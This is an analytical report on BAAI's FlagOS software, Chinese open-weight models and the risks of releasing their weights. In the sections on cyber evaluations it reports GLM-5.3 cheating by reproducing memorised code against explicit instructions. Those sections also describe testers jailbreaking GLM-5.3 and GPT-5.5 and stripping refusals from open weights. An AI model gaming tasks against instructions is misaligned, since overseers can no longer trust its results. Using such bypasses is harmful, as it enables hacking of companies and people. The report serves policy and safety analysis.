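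BAAI has relied on Alibaba quite a lot. Alibaba Cloud contributed data to CCI4.0, and BAAI planned to use Qwen2.5-72B to label training text for its OpenSeek project. OpenSeek's largest model so far also started from a Qwen model.

### DeepSeek

BAAI has tuned DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash for two chips. According to BAAI's FlagOS 2.2 press text, FlagOS made each request 18% to 20% faster on Nvidia's H100, and 83% to 92% faster on T-Head's 810E than the usual software for that chip. The two tests had different settings, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, one would expect a larger gain on the 810E, because Nvidia's software has had years of tuning and leaves less room for improvement.

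But DeepSeek doesn't need BAAI to run its models. On 20 October 2026 it published DeepInfer, its internal software for serving models, which works on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer，兼容英伟达与昇腾，为V4.1 Flash提供高吞吐低延迟服务* (2026) reported that DeepSeek already served V4.1 Flash with it and would add code for future models. On 1 December DeepSeek released its production code for Ascend. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) reported a speed of 137.9 tokens a second for a single request on Huawei's newer 950DT, with inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens.

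Chip makers can also support new models without FlagOS. Moore Threads adapted DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to run on its S5000 chip using its own software and SGLang, a common serving framework, according to 金融界's *摩尔线程称已完成DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash适配，MTT S5000实现Day-0支持* (2026).

DeepInfer supports fewer kinds of chip than FlagOS, but both can serve a strong model on Ascend, which is the use that matters most to many Chinese companies. DeepInfer's developers also know DeepSeek's models best. A company that wants to run only DeepSeek on Ascend will probably start with DeepInfer. FlagOS is a stronger option for a company that runs several labs' models on several kinds of chip.

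### OpenSeek

In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's R1 became famous, BAAI started OpenSeek, a community project to build models that "surpass DeepSeek". BAAI's *OpenSeek* page reasonably argues that although DeepSeek had published its weights and academics were proposing many improvements, those proposals often lacked complete code, good data or enough computing power to test them. BAAI planned to open the whole process, including training data, and make it work on chips other than Nvidia's.

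OpenSeek's first main model, OpenSeek-Small-v1, has 1.4 billion parameters, of which 0.4 billion are active at a time. OpenSeek says that the model's design is similar to DeepSeek-V3's and that it was trained on 720 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 is nearly 500 times larger, with 671 billion parameters, and was trained on about 20 times as much data, or 14.8 trillion tokens. OpenSeek-Small could be used to test methods and data, but it would not be expected to rival DeepSeek-V3.

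For the next phase, FlagAI-Open announced a competition with cash prizes, whose finalists would jointly train a 16-billion-parameter model of the DeepSeek-V3 type. The releases listed on BAAI's *OpenSeek* page don't include such a model, though they include OpenSeek-Mid-v1, from May 2026, which used a different approach.

BAAI built OpenSeek-Mid from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. It doubled the width of one part of each layer, then duplicated a block of layers, which increased the model from 4 billion to 10.6 billion parameters. It then used FlagScale to train the enlarged model on about 2 trillion more tokens of public data. In *OpenSeek-Mid-v1* (2026), BAAI reports an average of 69.99 across 14 tests, against 69.20 for the larger Qwen3-14B. OpenSeek-Mid did much better on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge (66.57 against 56.00), and worse on MBPP, a programming test (76.19 against 84.92).

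This is a good result for a non-profit, but two things make it look better than it is. BAAI says the model needed 18 times less training data than Qwen3-14B, but that counts only the data used after BAAI enlarged Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained on 36 trillion tokens. OpenSeek-Mid inherited much of what Qwen3-4B had learned. BAAI also built the final model by averaging five saved versions, chosen partly for their scores on tests that appear in the final comparison. This could matter because the overall lead is only 0.79 points.

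None of the comparisons includes a DeepSeek model. OpenSeek has produced useful experiments and a real test of FlagScale, but it has not come close to its stated aim. Its best model also depends on one of the companies whose position BAAI once hoped to challenge.

### Why the labs open their models

Alibaba's motives are the easiest to see because it sells more than models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes Qwen as part of one system of models, chips, cloud services and applications. By mid-2025 developers had built more than 113,000 models on Qwen, and each of those developers is a possible customer for Alibaba's cloud.

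Alibaba has not always released the weights of its best models. It kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, and Jordamøn (2026) counted three more closed releases within three days in spring 2026, including Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus. Qwen3.8's largest model has open weights, but under a special licence. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) reports that the licence sets a revenue limit of $50 million for businesses that compete in model hosting or coding assistants. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

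Qwen's flagship had open weights in August 2026, but the hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max, includes features that the downloadable model lacks. Alibaba has since opened a small Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, but that doesn't show whether it will open the largest one.

Zhipu has been more consistently open. GLM-5.2, its flagship in June, has no such revenue limit. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026) treats GLM-5.3, released on 14 August, as the next contender for best open-weight model, but doesn't give its licence. Zhipu sells access to its models, and a strong free model is good advertising for a company much smaller than Alibaba. Zhipu has also been on the US Entity List since January 2025, so it has its own reasons to want its models to run on Chinese chips.

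DeepSeek presents DeepInfer as a way to cut costs and electricity use for everyone. Reputation probably matters too. Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* (2025) noted that DeepSeek had put relatively little effort into its chatbot and API and focused mostly on improving its core models. A lab like that gains more from openness, in researchers and influence, than it loses in sales.

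BAAI has no cloud or API business to promote with free models, so it can supply tools even when they help another lab's model. Interconnects put DeepSeek and Qwen at the top of its list of 19 labs, with Zhipu close behind, and gave BAAI only an honourable mention, chiefly for BGE. The ranking seems fair for models, but it gives almost no weight to software like FlagOS.

Hugging Face, by contrast, says that after R1, research institutes such as BAAI moved more effort into toolchains, evaluation and data, and away from the performance of single models. BAAI did move in this direction, and R1 may have sped up the shift, but it didn't start it. FlagOpen had tools, evaluation and data from its start in 2023, and BAAI presented FlagOS seven months before R1. BAAI's immediate response to R1 was in fact OpenSeek, an attempt to build a better model.

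### Does any lab depend on FlagOS?

No public evidence shows that Zhipu, Qwen or DeepSeek depends on FlagOS to train or serve its models. Lin told Gao that the FlagOS community works closely with leading Chinese model teams, but didn't name one that relies on FlagOS. Wu (2026), in *国产大模型与自主算力基座加速适配*, reports that Chinese chips handled all the traffic for an anonymous test version of GLM-5.3-Flash, but doesn't say which software ran on them.

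Among model developers, China Telecom comes closest. BAAI says the company added FlagGems to its training system for Ascend chips, replaced some of the existing operators and tested the result in full training runs. China Telecom has also open-sourced the code that connects FlagGems to the system. FlagGems was used in training, but in a system built on Huawei's software, which already had its own versions of the operators. Wu says China Telecom trained its latest model, Xing4.1-Preview, on 8,192 Ascend chips with Huawei's MindSpore framework, and doesn't mention FlagOS.

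Smaller chip makers are more likely to become dependent on FlagOS than the labs are. Lin said some no longer follow each new model themselves but wait for FlagOS to finish the port before announcing support. If FlagOS stopped, they would have to hire engineers to do that work again, while DeepSeek could carry on with DeepInfer.

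## Whether Chinese open-weight releases are safe

In June 2026, FlagOS's developers ported Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to four Chinese chips. The model was probably better at hacking than any other open-weight model at the time, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body. By the end of August, Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, which was even better at hacking.

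Companies can use a capable open-weight model to find flaws in their software before criminals do, but criminals can use it too. Some people therefore want labs to keep the weights of their most capable models private. They argue that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, that users can remove its safeguards, and that the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, everyone will soon have access to the dangerous abilities that closed models have now. Most of the detailed evidence is about hacking and is of little use for judging other dangers, such as biological weapons.

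### Nobody can recall the weights

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that developers of closed models can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model, and that they permanently lose these options if they publish the weights.

Permanence also has benefits. Users can rely on a model that its maker can't change or take away, and outsiders can examine it without permission. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers.

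Zheng and Li (2025), in *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence*, argue that openness helps a community find and fix flaws quickly. That works well for ordinary software, whose users want the fix, but badly against misuse, since a criminal has no reason to replace an old model with a safer one.

Outside testing does the most good before release, and it can be finished by then. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights.

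### Users can remove the safeguards

The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and runs separate systems to monitor requests and answers. An open-weight release includes only the trained refusals, which people who have the weights can often remove easily.

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. But it never refused when CAISI set it ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without saying anything malicious, so an attacker could have avoided a refusal on these tasks by not stating a motive.

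GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Those refusals are reassuring about misuse, but a security team doing legitimate work might have met them too.

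Zhipu took more care with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. In a news story by Baptista and Chen, an analyst at Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying weights for safety reasons. Zhipu also planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users, but it can enforce that only on its own service, because anyone who downloads the weights gets whatever abilities they contain.

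The delay doesn't seem to have achieved much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the released model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, so their comparison deserves some caution. But the security company Irregular got a similar result. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios.

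Safeguards on closed models also fail. Testers at UK AISI found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its protections, though a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Zhipu can likewise improve the safeguards in its next model, but it can't update the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

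Moonshot tried another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This ought to last longer than trained refusals, because a user would have to teach the model something it lacks, but how much it lacks is unclear. A lot of hacking is skilled programming, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the model 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. Someone with the right data could probably train much of the hacking ability back in.

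### How many months behind?

CAISI has tested a series of Chinese models. Its results, newest first, give a rough picture of the gap:

| Model | CAISI's evaluation | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, with UK AISI | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, but far below the best US models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar overall to a US model from six months earlier; at hacking, to one from four months earlier |
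| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI put it about eight months behind overall |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | CAISI rated it the most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |

UK AISI reached a similar figure using a different method. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. A longer test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. The gap had been six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

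Measuring a model's lag in months can hide a difference in the kinds of attack it can complete. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But all of Kimi's points came from the earlier stages of an attack. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious stage, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated company network, Kimi reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten, while the best US models reached step 28.5 on average.

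GLM-5.3 seems to have closed part of that gap. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete exploits on its own, which Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do, in April. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Irregular's tests, it completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trails the leading closed models, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported.

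Some of these scores may overstate the models' abilities. Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code. This makes a planted change much easier to spot, but it wouldn't help find a flaw that was already in the original. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it may not change the gap much.

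A second result is more worrying for ordinary users. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory to get the right answer, even when Irregular had explicitly told it not to. Zhipu had tried to train out this sort of cheating, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A model that ignores instructions in this way could cause problems for a company that gives it access to its systems, even if nobody is attacking the company.

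### Who gains from a release

Policy should focus on how much a release adds to what attackers can already do. Kimi K3 probably doesn't add very much. Four publicly available closed models had already completed the simulated network attack, and the network had no active defenders, so even a success there shows only that a model can attack small, weakly protected systems. GLM-5.3 adds more because it can build exploits and its safeguards barely work.

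Few people are priced out of using these models. UK AISI estimated that one long run of the network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models they roughly matched. Running a large model privately is much harder. FlagOS's version of GLM-5.2 for T-Head's chips has 753 billion parameters and needs 32 chips. Most people would therefore rent access from a hosting company, which could at least notice what they were doing, but well-funded criminals and governments could afford to run the model themselves.

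Open-weight models also help defenders. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry, a security company, called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for advanced security work. Closed labs can instead give defenders a head start. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This gave them a few months before similar open models arrived, which helps if they can repair the software in time.

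But somebody has to choose the trusted defenders. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that one day before Zhipu released GLM-5.2, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. A hospital or bank in another country could lose its best security tool overnight, which is the strongest reason not to leave capable AI entirely to closed labs. Zheng and Li make a similar economic argument that closed models encourage monopoly and dependence on one supplier.

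There is a good case for restricting open-weight releases of models at GLM-5.3's level, at least until outsiders have tested them and defenders have had time to use them. It is a weak argument against open weights in general, because letting anyone download an embedding model or a small language model doesn't make it dangerous.

### Censorship, data and rivalry

American criticism of Chinese models often mixes misuse with other complaints. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI combined security weaknesses and censorship in a single warning about developers, consumers and national security. That evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, as GovCon Exec's *NIST Review* describes. Each complaint needs a different remedy:

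- **Censorship** affects what a model tells its users about politics. Keeping the weights closed would make it worse, because outsiders couldn't retrain the model.
- **Data security** depends mostly on where the model runs. A company that uses a Chinese lab's app sends its data to that lab, but a company that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't have to.
- **Hijacking** happens when hidden instructions in an email or document take over an AI agent. It harms the person using the model. CAISI found that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2.
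- **Rivalry** would remain even if Chinese models were perfectly safe, because the United States would still worry about their spread and their military value.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Red Lines* (2026) that China's advanced AI is a serious and growing threat to US national security. A reader could accept that without thinking open weights are the main problem, or reject it and still worry about GLM-5.3.

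CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also put BAAI on the Entity List, so it isn't a neutral party in the rivalry. But UK AISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute had broadly similar findings on Chinese models and hacking. CAISI also published results that favoured Zhipu, such as the one on hijacking.

### Will Beijing keep models open?

Official Chinese accounts mostly stress the benefits of open weights. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) presents them as cheap, private and useful to developing countries, and doesn't discuss misuse. Chinese researchers are more willing to raise it. Zheng and Li warn that malicious users could extract sensitive information from open models or use them to spread falsehoods, and they want regulation that limits the risks without stifling new work.

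Another Chinese worry is losing control of AI. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This danger is different from criminals misusing a downloaded model, and keeping weights closed wouldn't prevent it, because a lab can lose control of a model it never releases.

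*Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, by He, predicts that China will stay open "for now". While Chinese companies are catching up, open models help them find users abroad and win support from developing countries. If the companies take the lead, the paper argues, they will have more reason to protect their weights. As signs of this, it cites reports that China is keeping AI talent from leaving the country, the forced cancellation of Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus, and reported controls on foreign access to the most advanced weights.

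China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 fit this prediction only partly. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including the deployment of restricted models overseas. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Officials are therefore leaving room for openness, but the licensing requirement would still give them a way to stop a future release.

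He is probably right that the policy is conditional, but the prediction is of limited use because almost any company or government would reconsider openness if its interests changed. Alibaba has already kept some of its best models closed for a time, even though it wasn't ahead of its competitors. Safety concerns could also end open releases before China takes the lead in AI, especially if criminals use a Chinese model in a serious attack. In either case, Beijing could close only future models. GLM-5.3 is dangerous because its release can't be undone, but for the same reason, users abroad can keep it.

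### FlagOpen's share of the risk

FlagOpen does three different things that could matter here, and they carry very different risks.

Tools such as FlagGems can make any model cheaper to run, including dangerous ones, but publishing them does not give anyone a model.

Publishing weights could make a new dangerous ability available, but BAAI's own releases are unlikely to do so. BGE-M3 only helps with search, and OpenSeek-Mid is about as good as an older Qwen model that anyone could already download.

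FlagRelease republishes other labs' weights in versions for particular chips. Its version of GLM-5.2 made the model easier to run on Chinese hardware but didn't make new capabilities available, because the weights were already public.

Porting a model could also change how it behaves. FlagOS checks its ports for accuracy, but its model card for the T-Head version of GLM-5.2 reports no safety tests. Small numerical differences that barely affect accuracy probably don't affect refusals much either, but nobody has shown that for this port.

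According to the same card, FlagEval, BAAI's evaluation platform, has evaluated more than 800 models on over 20 kinds of task. The card mentions no tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with hacking or biology, which is a gap in BAAI's work. BAAI could start filling it with little effort. CAISI's basic test of malicious hacking requests has only 30 questions, and FlagOS could run something similar on the original model and every port. This would catch safeguards damaged by porting, but it wouldn't do much about GLM-5.2's own safeguards, which were weak to begin with.

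### Does FlagOS weaken chip controls?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. One safety justification is that Chinese labs with less computing power will take longer to build dangerous models, giving everyone else more time to prepare. Software that gets more out of Chinese chips weakens this effect. If the doubling that BAAI reported on Huawei's Ascend 910B holds more widely, a company with 1,000 of these chips could do work that used to need about 2,000.

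FlagOS can't manufacture chips, and its best results are for running finished models. Training a frontier model needs thousands of chips working together for weeks, and there is much less evidence that FlagOS helps with this. Huawei, DeepSeek and others also write their own software for Chinese chips, so much of the improvement would have happened without BAAI.

FlagOS probably weakens chip export controls a little, mostly by making smaller makers' chips more useful. How much that matters for safety depends on whether the controls were slowing Chinese labs. Those labs came within months of the frontier despite the controls, though they might have come closer without them. The controls also can't stop anyone from running a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in a country that can buy them freely.

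### BAAI's own safety work

BAAI took an early interest in AI ethics. In May 2019 it issued the Beijing AI Principles, which cover the research, use and governance of AI, as Digital Watch's *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* notes. In March 2024 it helped host a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. The participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own.

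That line is now relevant to BAAI's engineering. GLM-5.2 probably did not reach it, since it stalled about a third of the way through the UK's simulated attack, but GLM-5.3 is closer. The hacking tests covered GLM-5.3, whereas BAAI has worked on GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that may be less capable. BAAI helped draw the line, so it would still be well placed to check whether the smaller model crosses it.

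The Wire China reported that putting BAAI on the Entity List was set to make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. This is plausible because, although the listing restricts exports and doesn't ban meetings, universities and companies often avoid listed organisations rather than pay lawyers to find out what is allowed. Joint testing could be especially difficult if it meant giving BAAI controlled software or technical data.

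Contact hasn't stopped altogether. People from American organisations appeared on stage with Lin Yonghua in Shanghai in July 2026, but they were there to discuss open computing, which is much easier to do than sharing the results of dangerous-capability tests.
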